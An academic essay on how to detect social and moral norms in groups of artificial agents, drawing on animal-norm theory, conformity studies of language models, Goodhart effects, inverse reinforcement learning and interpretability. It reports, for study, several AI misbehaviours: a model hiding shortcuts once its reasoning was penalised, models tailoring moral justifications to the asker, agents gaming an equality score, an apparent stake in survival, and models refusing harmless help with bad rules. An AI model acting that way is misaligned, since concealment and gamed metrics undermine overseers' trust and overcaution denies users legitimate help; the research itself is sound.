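In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, the philosophers Westra and Andrews define a *normative regularity* as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community". *Social maintenance* is their term for the reactions that keep a norm in place, such as gossip, praise or a refusal to cooperate. Nobody has to intend these reactions as sanctions. For example, if a group avoids a newcomer only because the newcomer's behaviour is confusing, the avoidance can still make the newcomer conform.

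The definition deliberately leaves out psychology. Other theorists require members to represent a rule, to feel motivated to follow it for its own sake, or to have beliefs about what others think they ought to do. Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, in *In search of animal normativity*, object that these theorists disagree about what underlies norms even in humans, so nobody can use their criteria as a checklist for chimpanzees. A dispute about animal culture similarly stalled in the 1990s because sceptics insisted that culture required teaching or imitation. The dispute moved on when researchers first looked for socially learned traditions and then asked how the animals learned them. They have since found traditions in species as different as chimpanzees and fruit flies.

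This reasoning applies even more strongly to programs, which may produce norms in ways no animal does. But the definition also covers some strange cases. When Mormon crickets run short of protein and salt, they march in swarms up to 10 kilometres long, each chasing the insect in front and fleeing the one behind, which may eat it. Being eaten is a penalty for not marching, so the march counts as a normative regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) reports the objection that this surely isn't a social norm. Westra and Andrews accept the result and compare the crickets to people who learn to walk on an escalator because others jostle them when they stand still.

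An observer can look for social maintenance by watching how bystanders treat violators, or by checking whether individuals conform less when nobody can see them. In one experiment, the highest-ranking female in a chimpanzee group had learned to trade one type of token for a carrot. Most of the others discovered that another type would get them a grape, which they preferred, but they kept trading for carrots. Westra and colleagues suggest repeating the choice in private. If the chimpanzees then took the grape, the presence of others would explain at least part of their conformity.

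Some norms are so effective that nobody breaks them, which leaves no reactions to observe. Westra and Andrews therefore ask what would happen if somebody did. If the agents are programs, a researcher can find out by forcing one to break the rule.

### Three tests for artificial agents

Anagnou and Salge turn the animal definition into a procedure for any group of agents. They divide social maintenance into three conditions. First, the agents must be able to affect one another. Second, each must have a *stake*, something it acts as if it cares about. An observer can identify a stake by threatening it and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. Third, the agents must be able to raise or lower one another's stakes through reward or punishment.

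Correlated behaviour does not establish that agents affect one another. Suppose two animals each visit the waterhole on half of all days, always on the same days, because both go when it is hot. The *mutual information* between their actions, which measures how much one action tells an observer about the other, is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

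The mutual information between the two animals' visits is the highest possible for two actions with two equally likely options, even though neither animal influences the other. If a researcher keeps one animal away on randomly chosen days and the other still visits as before, the causal flow of information between them is zero. Anagnou and Salge therefore use mutual information when they can only observe, and causal flow when they can intervene.

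They also add a requirement that the animal definition lacks, which is that similar groups must be able to settle on different patterns. The whole procedure has three tests:

| Test | What the researcher does | What a failure indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Measures whether the agents' behaviour becomes more alike | There is no shared pattern to explain |
| Social maintenance | Removes the agents' means of affecting one another's stakes, and checks whether the pattern disappears | *Environmental scaffolding*: the surroundings produce the pattern (unless the group maintained it earlier) |
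| Multiple equilibria | Runs the group many times from similar starting points, and checks whether it reaches different patterns | *Social scaffolding*: the agents' interaction produces the pattern but always leads to the same one |

The equilibria test needs many runs. If a group reaches an alternative pattern in 5% of runs, an observer who does 20 runs has a 36% chance of missing it. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

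### Trading speed and prices

Anagnou and Salge illustrate social scaffolding with a race between trading firms. The firm that reacts first to a price change takes the profit, so each tries to be milliseconds faster than its rivals. A dedicated fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The economist Eric Budish and colleagues, whose 2015 study supplied the example, describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The firms' spending only raises the speed needed to capture opportunities for profit and doesn't remove those opportunities.

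The race for trading speed passes the test of social maintenance, because no firm would pay for speed if it had no rivals. But it fails the equilibria test, because every market with this design develops a race towards the fastest speed that technology allows. If all the firms held back, the first to invest in speed would start the race. Changing the market's rules, for instance by processing orders in frequent batches, would end it.

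Anagnou and Salge use the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiments as a contrasting case. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the programs settled on different prices depending on their history, so they pass the equilibria test. Anagnou and Salge also treat the price wars as sanctions, but this is less secure because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the price wars failed to deter profitable departures.

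Calvano and colleagues found that programs without memory, which could not retaliate, made only modest extra profits. This doesn't establish that the high prices were socially maintained, because a program without memory also can't match its rival's last price or return to a pattern after a disturbance. A better test would leave the memory intact and block only the price cuts that follow a deviation. The same care is necessary in any group, because agents often use the same abilities to punish and to coordinate.

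### When the others are lines of text

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many people went along with the actors. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, found that language models also conform to a group that exists only in their prompt. The accuracy of the model they examined hardly fell when the group's members gave different wrong answers, so the group's agreement mattered more than its presence.

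The candidate norm here is to agree with the group. It passes Anagnou and Salge's test of regularity but fails their test of social maintenance, because lines of text can't react to the model.

The model still conforms because of what Anagnou and Salge call an *emulated stake*. It acts as though agreement mattered because it learned from the writing of people who cared about agreement. An experimenter can also supply a stake in the prompt, for example by telling the model to maximise its points, but that stake lasts only as long as the conversation. An emulated stake is part of the trained model, so it can affect any group the model joins. Since nobody put it there deliberately, researchers usually discover it afterwards.

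People conform partly because others may be right and partly because they want others to accept them. It matters which of these motives the model emulates, because only the wish for acceptance gives others a reward they can grant or withhold.

Recent models seem to treat a unanimous group largely as evidence. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, fill a gap in a sentence 100 times each. They then asked each model to choose between words, after telling it that other participants had all picked a word it tended not to choose. Reporting ten such participants raised the rate at which models chose that word by an average of 49 percentage points if the model had sometimes written the word itself, 30 points if it had never written the word but the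 meaning was close to that of its favourite, and zero if the meaning was very different. If the models had been conforming mainly to fit in, they would presumably have moved at least a little towards the distant words, as Asch's participants did towards lines that were plainly the wrong length.

There is also evidence for a social stake, although it comes from older models. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had models vote on questions with no correct answer, such as whether to display a banana or an apple. Most models conformed more when colleagues could see their votes. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to this, but it switched to its colleagues' choice much more often when the vote would count in a performance review. The options were the same in every case, so trying to be right can't explain these differences. A sceptic could say that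 the models were only imitating how employees behave in stories about meetings. That is consistent with Anagnou and Salge's view, since they call the stake emulated and claim only that the model acts as if it had one.

Anagnou and Salge also describe a simulation in which language-model agents learned that they would die if their energy ran out. When a task required crossing a lethal zone, GPT-4o and several other models completed it only 33% of the time. Anagnou and Salge interpret this as a sign that the models have something like a stake in surviving, probably acquired from text that treats death as bad, though they consider this evidence weaker than the evidence on conformity. If agents like these could take energy from one another, they would have an effective sanction that no designer had planned.

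To confirm that a sanction works, an observer has to measure whether agents change their behaviour. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language model may respond to criticism by apologising and promising to change, and then carry on as before. If harsher criticism produces only longer apologies, the criticism isn't affecting anything the model has at stake.

### Is training a form of social maintenance?

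Westra and colleagues count rewards for conformity as social maintenance. A language model that learned to be polite because people rated polite answers higher might therefore seem to follow a norm that its raters maintain.

Anagnou and Salge agree that this training is an unusual kind of social maintenance. Someone who teaches a dog to sit for a treat uses a stake the dog already has, its liking for food, whereas the developer supplies the model's stake along with the lesson. Once the model is in use, the reward stops, but an emulated stake in pleasing people remains. Even if a thousand copies of the model are all polite to one another, they are not maintaining politeness as a group unless they respond to a copy's rudeness in a way that makes rudeness rarer.

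This answer holds only if the community excludes the developers. Westra and Andrews let researchers choose a community's boundaries but ask them to justify the choice. If a company monitors its models and retrains any that are rude, it is reacting to violations much as a parent does, and one could reasonably say that the company and its models together have a norm of politeness. But that norm would exist mostly because of the company, so it would be a poor example of a norm that emerged among the models.

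When agents learn together, a fine that one agent imposes on another changes the reward from which the other learns, so the group maintains its own pattern during training. An observer should therefore run the test of social maintenance while the agents can still learn. If the researcher has switched off learning, a pattern may survive the removal of every sanction because the agents can no longer learn to behave differently.

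### Must a norm be arbitrary?

The equilibria test is hard to apply to moral norms because it requires that a group could have ended up with a different rule. Driving on the left meets that requirement, but many people think the rule against hurting others for fun is not arbitrary in this way. Jotwell's review of Southwood describes moral judgements as "essentially practice-independent", and it would be no surprise if separate groups arrived at the same practice-independent rule. *Norms and Conventions* (Southwood and Eriksson, 2011) argues that norms and conventions differ in both concept and function, and that treating one as a kind of the other is a serious mistake. On this view, a test for arbitrariness would be a test for conventions.

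Altruistic agents illustrate the problem. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, every group whose members put a weight above 1/2 on the other's payoff should end up cooperating, so these groups would fail the equilibria test. They would also fail the test of social maintenance, because their members need no sanctions to cooperate. It is fairly natural to say that such agents have good dispositions but no norm.

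The case is harder if each agent gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.4 and finds it rewarding to rebuke anyone who defects. Cooperating takes 1 from an agent's own payoff and gives the other 2, which is worth 0.8 to the agent, so without rebukes it does better by 0.2 if it defects. If a rebuke lowers the defector's reward by 1, defecting is worse by 0.8, whatever the other player does. If the agents consider only the present round, every group will then cooperate, and will stop if a researcher blocks the rebukes.

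These agents care about one another, but not quite enough, and their reactions to harmful conduct make up for this. Kitcher thinks the first moral rules did something close to this for our ancestors. Yet the procedure puts the agents' rule in the same class as the race for trading speed, because no group of them could have ended up with a different rule. Some human norms may be similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions prohibitions of incest and battery as possible universals. If every society was bound to ban battery, that ban would fail the test, even though a local way of greeting people would pass it.

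Anagnou and Salge might reply that even universal rules vary in detail. The details would then count as norms, but the ban on battery itself, which is the part most people would call moral, still would not. Societies that ban battery differ over who may hit whom, with what excuse, and what happens to the offender. Sharecropping is similar, since the risk of a bad harvest helps to explain why people share crops at all, but each village sets its own shares.

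One could instead relax Anagnou and Salge's test by counting alternatives that would be stable if a group started with them, even if no group reaches them from ordinary starting points. Many universal rules would then qualify as norms, because punishment can stabilise almost anything, including a duty to hit people, as Boyd and Richerson showed. The relaxed test would also classify words in the naming game more sensibly. Very large groups of language models playing this game always settle on the same word, although another would be stable, so under the strict test a shared word can be a norm in a small group and stop being one when the group grows. But agents are still more likely to fail the test the more firmly they hold a moral concern. The rebuking agents fail even the relaxed test, because their concern for one another and their reaction to defectors are fixed, so no other rule would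 be stable among them.

A better repair is to use the equilibria test to sort norms into kinds, rather than to decide whether a group has a norm at all. Westra and colleagues already do something similar. Their broadest class, normative regularities, can include patterns found in every community of a species, and their example is incest taboos. A narrower class contains the norms that distinguish one community from another. Under this scheme, the rebuking agents have a norm but not a local custom.

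The trading race could then be excluded because the slow firm's loss doesn't depend on how others react to it. Suppose a researcher slows down one trading firm and prevents its rivals from changing their behaviour in response. The firm still loses, because the others were already faster. If the researcher instead prevents the rebuking agents from reacting to a defector, the defector gains 0.2. The maintenance test could therefore require that violators lose only because others react to what they did, which would separate the two cases without requiring either outcome to be arbitrary. The test would still count as a norm any rule that groups enforce by reacting to violations, including cruel and pointless ones, which is appropriate if the aim is to detect norms rather than approve of them.

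### Rules that outlast their sanctions

People sometimes wait for the walk signal when there are no cars and nobody is watching. Westra and Andrews distinguish *internalised* norms like this one, which persist after sanctions stop, from norms that need constant enforcement. Anagnou and Salge count a persisting pattern as socially maintained if the same community maintained it earlier. An observer therefore needs to know the group's history. If the agents are programs, the observer can rerun that history without the sanctions and see whether the rule ever forms.

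In a reward learner, however, persistence may be only a delay. Suppose a Q-learner gets 0 for obeying a rule and 1 for breaking it, but has always paid a fine of 5 for a violation. It has learned that breaking the rule brings −4. Now the fines stop. If each new experience moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it has just received, then after *n* unpunished violations the estimate is

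$$1 - 5 \times 0.9^n$$

This rises above 0 at the sixteenth violation. If the agent tries a random action 5% of the time, and half of those actions break the rule, sixteen violations take about 640 rounds on average. An observer who watched for 500 rounds would probably see the agent obey almost all the time with no sanction in force, and might conclude that it had internalised the rule.

An agent like this can keep the rule permanently only if it stops exploring or learning, or if obedience itself becomes part of its reward. The pedestrian seems different, because he or she has presumably crossed on red often enough to know that it can go unpunished. To tell the two apart, an observer could let the agent discover that violations now go unpunished, then see whether it still obeys. Language models whose training has ended are harder to test this way. They can learn during a conversation that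 nobody punishes violations, but the next conversation starts from the same trained model, with whatever habits training left.

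## How could one tell a moral norm from a proxy?

Suppose every member of a foraging group leaves berries for whichever neighbour has least, and the others scold any member that doesn't. An observer has already established that this is a norm. It may exist because the neighbour's hunger matters to the members, but several other causes could produce the same behaviour.

The members might share only to avoid the scolding. If they are language models whose training rewarded answers that people liked, they might share because it looks good to whoever reads the record. They might share out of a habit that was once rewarded and that nothing has disturbed since. They might be copying human stories in which decent people share. Or they might be tracking a quantity that always coincided with feeding the hungry during training, such as how equal the piles of berries are.

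People follow moral norms for some of these reasons too. A taxpayer who pays only out of fear of the inspector still lives in a society with a norm against cheating, so we can conclude little about a group from one member who acts out of fear or imitation. The problem is more serious if nobody in the group has any other reason for acting or reacting as they do, because the sharing would then stop as soon as the scolding, the reader or the convenient quantity disappeared.

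### When a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once somebody aims at it. Suppose a designer wants the poorer of two agents to eat well, and rewards the richer one for equality. The score, taken from Tennant and colleagues' experiments, is 1 minus the ratio of the gap between the two shares to their sum. The richer agent has 11 berries and its neighbour has 1. In training, the richer agent can carry up to four berries to its neighbour. Later it discovers that it can throw berries away instead, but it only has time to do one or the other.

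| What the richer agent does | Shares | Equality score | Poorer agent eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11, 1 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Carries two berries across | 9, 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Carries four berries across | 7, 5 | 0.83 | 5 |
| Throws ten berries away | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first three rows, the score and the poorer agent's meal rise together. An agent that has learned to raise the score and an agent that has learned to feed its neighbour both carry four berries, so we could not tell them apart by watching them in training. Once they can throw berries away, the agent that has learned to raise the score does so, leaving its neighbour no better off than if it had done nothing.

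The law also applies to tests of morality. *MoReBench* (2025) asks language models to reason about moral dilemmas and scores their written reasoning by how many criteria it meets from lists written by experts in moral philosophy. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so the paper also reports a score that corrects for length. Without the correction, a developer could raise a model's score partly by making its answers longer.

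### The same conduct from different motives

Even without a flawed measure, conduct can fit several motives equally well. Take an altruist that gives the other player's payoff a weight of a = 0.6, and an inequity-averse agent that loses β = 0.5 for each unit by which it is ahead and doesn't mind being behind. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, both do best to cooperate with a cooperator. A new choice, between 3 units each and an outcome in which the agent gets 2 and the other gets 7, separates them:

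| Outcome (own payoff, other's payoff) | Altruist's reward | Inequity-averse agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a cooperator (3, 3) | 4.8 | 3 |
| Defect on a cooperator (4, 1) | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| The new option (2, 7) | 6.2 | 2 |

The altruist gives up a unit so that the other can gain four. The inequity-averse agent keeps the equal split.

An observer who saw the agent choose the equal split could still be wrong about its motive. An altruist with the same a = 0.6 that also loses 0.3 for each unit by which it is behind would get 4.7 from the new option and 4.8 from the equal split, so it would choose equality too. A further choice between (7, 1) and (5, 4) would distinguish the two, because this envious altruist takes (7, 1) and the inequity-averse agent takes (5, 4). There are always other possible mixtures of motives, and each needs another choice to test for it.

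Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved a general result of this kind in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and works back to a reward that would explain it. Let V(s) be the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can expect from state s if it goes on behaving as it does. A reward function explains the behaviour if, in every state s and for every alternative action a,

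$$\sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) - P(s' \mid s, a)\big]\, V(s') \ge 0$$

Here P is the probability that an action leads from s to the next state s′, and π(s) is what the agent actually does. The condition holds when no other action would lead to anything better. If the reward is zero everywhere, V is also zero everywhere, and the condition holds for any behaviour. Many other rewards usually satisfy it too. Ng and Russell suggested preferring a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin, but this only picks one of the rewards that fit.

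Their result assumes that the agent is good at getting reward. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into action. If an agent leaves berries for a hungry neighbour, three explanations fit its behaviour perfectly. It might be competently pursuing the neighbour's welfare, it might be pursuing the neighbour's hunger but choosing the worst possible action every time, or it might have no aim and simply be disposed to leave berries.

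Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the odd explanations, because some of them are about as simple as any that fit, measured by the length of the program needed to state them. To rule them out, the observer has to bring in an assumption from elsewhere about how the agent's actions relate to its aims.

Both results hold even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every state, so watching for longer wouldn't help. But a researcher who built the agents knows something about how they learn, and can reasonably assume that they are moderately competent. With that assumption, the researcher can change the agents' world so that particular motives would lead to different actions. This can rule out the competing motives that matter, though it won't identify the one true motive.

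### Raising the cost of helping

One early attempt varied how much it cost an agent to help. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) begins with somebody who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. If the date leaves, or the shifts get longer, this person should give up sooner than somebody who came to help. The paper therefore proposes two criteria for saying that one agent acts more morally than another. The more moral agent should be less sensitive to rising costs when the behaviour is morally relevant, and should adapt to them normally when the behaviour is morally neutral. The second criterion is meant to exclude agents that ignore all costs.

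Mao and colleagues built a small world with red and yellow fruit, on trees and on shrubs. A tall agent can reach and digest all the fruit but cannot see the difference between the colours. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It can reach only the shrubs, succeeds in just 30% of its attempts to pick from them, and cannot see which plants are too high for it. They counted an act of help when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picked it and dropped it, and the short agent ate it. The failed attempt works as a signal because the tall agent has no other way to identify the fruit its companion can digest.

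Helping meant giving up more food when a desert separated the yellow fruit from the red, because the tall agent could eat nothing while it crossed. The desert was 0 to 15 cells wide in training and 0 to 20 in the test, which included widths new to the agents. Their networks no longer changed during the test, but the agents had a memory that let them adjust to their situation.

The tall agent's reward was its own fruit minus the guilt penalty that Hughes and colleagues used, which subtracts β for each unit by which the tall agent's running total of reward exceeds the short agent's. Both totals decayed by 2.5% at each step. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, A with β = 0.75, B with 0.5 and C with 0.25. The short agents were rewarded only for their own fruit. All three tall agents helped less as the desert widened, and C stopped helping altogether. A consistently helped more than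 B.

This meets the first criterion, but Mao and colleagues did not test the second, and they say they can't yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. The agents may just be inflexible. If the short agent were gone, the tall agent could help no one, but Mao and colleagues doubt it would notice and act differently. There was also only one tall agent for each β, and two agents with the same reward can learn different things, so some of the gap between A and B could be an accident of training.

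### Does rising cost reveal a motive or only a weight?

A short calculation suggests that the experiment would have come out this way even if nothing deserved the name of a motive. Suppose an act of help takes *c* from the helper and gives *b* to the other, and the helper stays ahead throughout. The gap shrinks by *b* + *c*, so the helper's reward changes by −*c* + β(*b* + *c*). Helping is worthwhile if

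$$c < \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, b$$

When help is worth 1 unit to the other agent, the helper should be willing to give up as much as 3 units with β = 0.75, 1 unit with β = 0.5 and a third of a unit with β = 0.25. These figures ignore the running totals, so they don't translate into desert widths. Mao and colleagues observed the same order. The most an agent will give up to help is thus a rough estimate of the β that the designer chose.

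Other motives can produce the same result. An altruist helps as long as *c* is less than *ab*, so an altruist with a = 3 stops helping at the same value of *c* as agent A. So does an agent that cares about nobody but receives 3 units for every fruit it delivers. The comparison with a neutral task would not distinguish these agents. If the agent rewarded for deliveries gets only a small reward for the neutral task, it will drop that task quickly and keep helping, and so pass both criteria.

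It would be more revealing to hold the cost steady and change what the help achieves:

| Change | Inequity-averse agent | Altruist | Agent paid per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The short agent already has more than the tall one | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The short agent can no longer digest the fruit | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| The payments end | Continues | Continues | Stops |

Research on animals uses a similar method. Mao and colleagues explain that a purposive action stops once its result loses its value, while a habit continues. A tall agent that kept delivering fruit to a companion that couldn't eat it would be acting out of habit, even if it crossed a wide desert to do so.

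Agent A can also avoid the penalty without helping, by eating less to close the gap. Mao and colleagues counted acts of help, so their results don't show whether a tall agent ever did this, but the flaw is the same as in the example with the discarded berries.

The cost test has some merit because people expect a moral commitment, such as a promise, to hold even when keeping it means some personal loss. An agent that stops helping at the slightest loss to itself probably has no moral norm of helping, so the test can provide evidence against a moral norm even though it cannot establish one.

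### Imitated reasons

Unlike simple foragers, language models can explain at length why they share. These explanations would be excellent evidence if they reported what produced the conduct. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. It uses the term *facsimile problem* for the possibility that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. For example, a model trained on many discussions of a famous dilemma can reproduce a good answer along with the reasons for it.

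UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's co-authors works, describes several remedies. Evaluators should write new cases that no model has read, and design them so that the familiar answer is wrong. One of the paper's examples is a sperm donation within a family, which is worded like a case of incest but lacks the facts that usually justify the taboo. A model fails if it objects to the donation "for reasons applicable to typical cases of incest."

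Evaluators should also put the same case in different formats. In one study that Haas and colleagues cite, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Evaluators should also vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. They can also argue against the model's answer, since a model that ends up "yielding to the rebuttal even if its initial answer was appropriate" shows little grasp of its reasons.

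A model that responds to every relevant change in cases it has never seen, and ignores every irrelevant one, can't be repeating stored answers. It must have learned something general, but that could be what people approve of, in which case the model is still imitating them.

There is direct evidence that an agent's stated reasons can differ from its actions. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, 2026) collected more than 600 responses by 13 language models to six classic dilemmas. Nearly all were in the style of the two highest stages of Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, where people appeal to general principles. Most human adults reason at the stage below, in terms of law and social order. Yet some of the models chose actions that did not match their justifications. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites earlier work in which models adapted their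 moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

Training can widen this gap. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

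### Finding what matters among what doesn't

Test cases usually leave out morally irrelevant details, so the model doesn't have to work out for itself which details matter. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' ethics and found that this was true of almost all of them. Only one required the model to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information.

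In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models and a group of ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Hundreds of other people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing who had written them. On twelve cases from published collections, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. By the fitted scores, judges would prefer GPT-4o's list of relevant features to a person's about 58% of the time.

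The results were different when Kilov and colleagues used twelve new cases from unpublished stories, removing morally loaded words and leaving in irrelevant details. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. Judges would prefer the list from the weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to a person's about 41% of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than other people.

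Unlike the old cases, the new ones were both unfamiliar and cluttered, so the drop might have come from having nothing to remember rather than from the clutter. The human answers also had an advantage, because Kilov and colleagues entered only the best of several for each case.

A follow-up by the same group, which Lazar reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, has superseded this result. It used 1,000 generated cases, each in a clean version and in versions with distracting material. Capable models picked out largely the same features either way, but a very small model did much worse with the distractions. Because the underlying case stays the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the distracting material. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy to tell good models apart. Still, it is no longer plausible that leading models recognise a moral issue only when someone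 has pointed it out.

### Moral rules, manners and bad rules

A system that has moral norms, rather than a general tendency to follow rules, should treat a cruel act differently from a rude one. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, which compared a language model's comments on both kinds of offence with people's, described it as far from obvious that a model could make this distinction.

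Recent models can at least label moral matters differently from other kinds. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses pairs of short phrases that differ by a word or so. One pair contrasts comforting and mocking a crying child (a moral matter), and another contrasts greeting and avoiding the host at a party (a matter of etiquette). Other pairs concern prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories sorted the pairs, and 227 were kept. When 14 small and medium-sized models completed the phrase "is a matter of", each chose the same category as the people for 81% to 92% of the pairs.

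This tests labels, but Turiel also asked whether an act would still be wrong if the authority allowed it. "Blind Refusal", a test Lazar describes, addresses the converse: it tests whether an agent treats a rule as binding merely because an authority made it. Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali wrote requests for help getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when helping would harm nobody. They added control cases in which refusing would be right.

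The GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both sets, and Grok helped in nearly all cases, including many of the harmful ones. Gemini and Claude distinguished better between the sets, but every model tested defended some rules that didn't deserve it. Lazar attributes this to training that teaches models to comply with the rules that apply to them, which leads them to enforce rules on users too.

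A model that refuses everything equally is apparently using whether an act is forbidden as a proxy for whether it would wrong somebody. The two go together in most requests, because rules against theft or fraud usually protect someone. They differ when a rule is bad or a cruel act is permitted.

### Evidence from inside a model

If conduct and stated reasons can both mislead, an observer may want to examine an agent's internal workings. This is easy with a simple Q-learner but reveals little, because it contains only estimates of reward. A language model contains far more, and researchers can now find and change parts of it that affect its moral answers.

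Liga and colleagues gave each model the worse version of a phrase, such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", and replaced the output of one component with its output for the better version. If the model's answer moved towards "right", that component contributed to the judgement. The components were *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. In each model, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads that had stood out most on an earlier set of moral phrases and tested whether they contributed more to moral judgements than to other judgements.

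These models judge a theft and a rude remark with largely the same parts. The heads' share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Removing the heads reduced a model's preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter, and by about as much for rudeness as for cruelty.

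That is evidence against a separate moral faculty, but the models may still make moral judgements. Railton pointed out that human moral judgement also seems to draw on general-purpose networks. Moral judgements might differ from other judgements in the information that goes into the shared machinery. Liga and colleagues found a little evidence for this. In seven of eight models, removing or exchanging the internal signal that marks a matter as moral weakened the moral preference by 2% to 11%, and weakened the other preferences less or not at all. They also compared phrases that differ only in who would suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. The models judged the risk to somebody else more harshly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and more leniently in none.

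Internal measurements can be proxies too. Researchers often look for *features*, patterns of activity that seem to stand for one idea, and call a feature moral if it responds to moral text. In one model, Liga and colleagues found 91 features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Their average activity on moral prompts was 0.150, but it fell to 0.007 when the last word changed from "morally" to "typically". Ending neutral prompts with "morally" raised it from 0.001 to 0.096. The features were mostly detecting the word "morally", so they would have been a poor measure of moral concern.

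It also matters whether the model uses the moral information that researchers can detect inside it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained detectors for six kinds of moral content and found that they shared a component more strongly than detectors for comparable non-moral concepts did. The relations among the six reflected the statistics of the training text, as one would expect if the model had absorbed how people write about morality. These detectors show that the information is present, but testing whether a decision depends on it requires removing the information and checking whether the decision changes.

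That sort of intervention could eventually address the question about the berries. A researcher would look for the model's representations of the neighbour's hunger and of an observer's presence, then replace each with its counterpart from a situation where the neighbour isn't hungry or nobody is watching. If the model stopped sharing after the first swap but kept sharing after the second, approval-seeking would be a poor explanation. Liga and colleagues' work is still some way from this, because their models are small by current standards and completed phrases about conduct rather than acting in a group.

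### Five tests

None of these methods is enough alone, but each can remove some explanations. For the group that shares berries, a researcher could make five changes:

| Test | What the researcher changes | Result expected of a moral norm of feeding the hungry | What that result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed costs | Sharing takes more effort, and so does some neutral task | Sharing outlasts the neutral task | A concern so weak that any small gain outweighs it, and indifference to costs in general |
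| No audience | Neither the other agents nor the evaluators appear to see who shares | Sharing continues | Approval-seeking and the pursuit of reputation |
| New cases | The need takes an unfamiliar form, or the usual gift becomes useless | Help follows the need, and useless gifts stop | Habit and the copying of familiar examples |
| Altered proxy | Equal piles no longer mean that everybody can eat | Help follows hunger, not equality | The particular proxy under test |
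| Removed sanctions | Fines and scolding end, and the agents have time to learn this | Sharing continues | Avoidance of punishment |

Sometimes we should expect the conduct to stop. Agents that kept giving berries to a neighbour that couldn't eat them would seem steadfast if we tested only whether they share when they lose by it, but foolish if we tested how they handle new cases.

A researcher should also make some of the changes together. Suppose sharing takes 2 units from an agent, a fine for not sharing takes 3, and approval for sharing is worth 3. If the researcher removes only the fine, the agent still gains 1 unit by sharing. If the researcher removes only the audience, and so the approval, while an automatic check still imposes the fine, sharing still leaves the agent 1 unit better off than not sharing. The agent therefore passes both tests without any concern for its neighbour. It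 stops sharing only when both the fine and the approval are gone.

Each test has a weakness. It is hard to convince a language model that nobody is watching, since a prompt that insists on privacy may itself suggest an evaluation. Fines can affect a learner's estimates long after they end. New cases must differ from those in training, and the results may depend on how much they differ. Lazar's group wrote series of seven statements in which some valuable feature steadily increases, and checked whether a model's preference for the statement increased with it. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model that had only learned to predict text. They did worse on subjects further from their alignment training, so a concern that looks general may hold only for subjects close to that training.

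The altered-proxy test has the most fundamental limit, because it eliminates only one proxy at a time and somebody has to think of each proxy first. A group that ignores equality may instead be tracking the number of complaints or the loudest neighbour. The results of Ng and Russell and of Armstrong and Mindermann imply that some rival explanation will always remain.

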